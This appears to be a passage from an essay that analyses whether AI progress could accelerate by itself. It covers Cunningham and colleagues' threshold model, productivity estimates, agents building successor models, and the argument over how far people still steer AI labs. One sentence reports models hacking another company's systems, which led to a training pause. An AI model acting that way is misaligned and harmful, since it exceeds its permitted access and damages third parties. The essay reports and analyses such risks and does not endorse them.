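Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The process sustains its own acceleration if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where *r* is how strongly research effort improves algorithms, *e* is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, and *c* is how strongly better algorithms raise capability.

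They set *r* at 1 because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate *c* at 6.5. The condition holds if each extra point on the index adds at least 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have to get at least 15 per cent more research done after switching to it.

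No study measures *e* directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a 1 per cent improvement in the algorithms would lead to a further improvement of about 0.6 per cent, so the effect would fade. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

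The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it applies to people's tasks, not to research as a whole. With labour at a third of the total, the gain would amount to only about 3 per cent a point. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and they expect the newest models to add more per point than older ones did. Their estimate is a reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration had begun by September 2026, but it is weak evidence of how far away it was.

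Even if the process passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. If AI can improve only some of the procedures used to train a model, the others will eventually limit the gain, just as the engineer with the fast calculating machine was limited by having to decide what to try. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI's improvement may accelerate first on tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up code, and be slower on the other things people want from it.

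### How AI differs from a chart

AI differs from the tools on a navigator's table in two ways that bear on these estimates. First, it can decide which step comes next and coordinate other workers, whereas people using a chart must decide for themselves when to take another bearing. An agent that leads a task receives a general instruction, breaks the work into parts, hands some of them to other agents, and decides when it has finished. Engelbart imagined a computer that took over this executive work for about a minute.

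An AI can evidently make good individual research decisions and still manage a whole project badly. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. But over several days, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at choosing when to abandon an approach.

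A better AI can also directly help to build its successor, whereas a navigator with a better chart still depends on surveyors to make the next one. The agents running Sonnet 5 found training methods for a model stronger than themselves. A company can also give a new model to thousands of agents at once, while a good plotter needs years of promotion through different jobs. In the earlier models of growth, this is the difference between tools that only help people work and tools that also do work themselves.

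### Is it still an ordinary distributed system?

Someone who accepts all this evidence can still argue that nothing fundamental has changed. A company's staff, agents, monitors and chips form a distributed system, much like the physicists and their cyclotron. People choose the goals and review the code. Experiments use much of the computing power, about 90 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, according to an estimate in Cunningham and colleagues. Faster thinking doesn't speed up a training run that has already started, and data may run short.

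People outside the research teams can slow the process too. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies can also stop their own work. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

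This view is right about how AI companies work today, but calling them distributed systems doesn't settle what happens next. Hutchins never required a distributed system to have a person at its centre. Thirty thousand agents passing results to one another with nobody directing them would fit his definition as well as a ship's crew does. The description would therefore stay true even if people went from doing most of the work to doing none of it.

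A better way to tell assistance from replacement is to take people out of one step and see whether the results get worse. Chen and colleagues did this for choosing a first idea and found no loss. Kirgis and colleagues took people out of nearly all of a project and got two papers that experts rejected. Companies could run the same test on code review, choosing experiments, or deciding whether to give up on a project. For some of these steps, they would first need an independent way to judge the results, and people may have to do that judging. Even if removing people never made the results worse, the agents would still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish.
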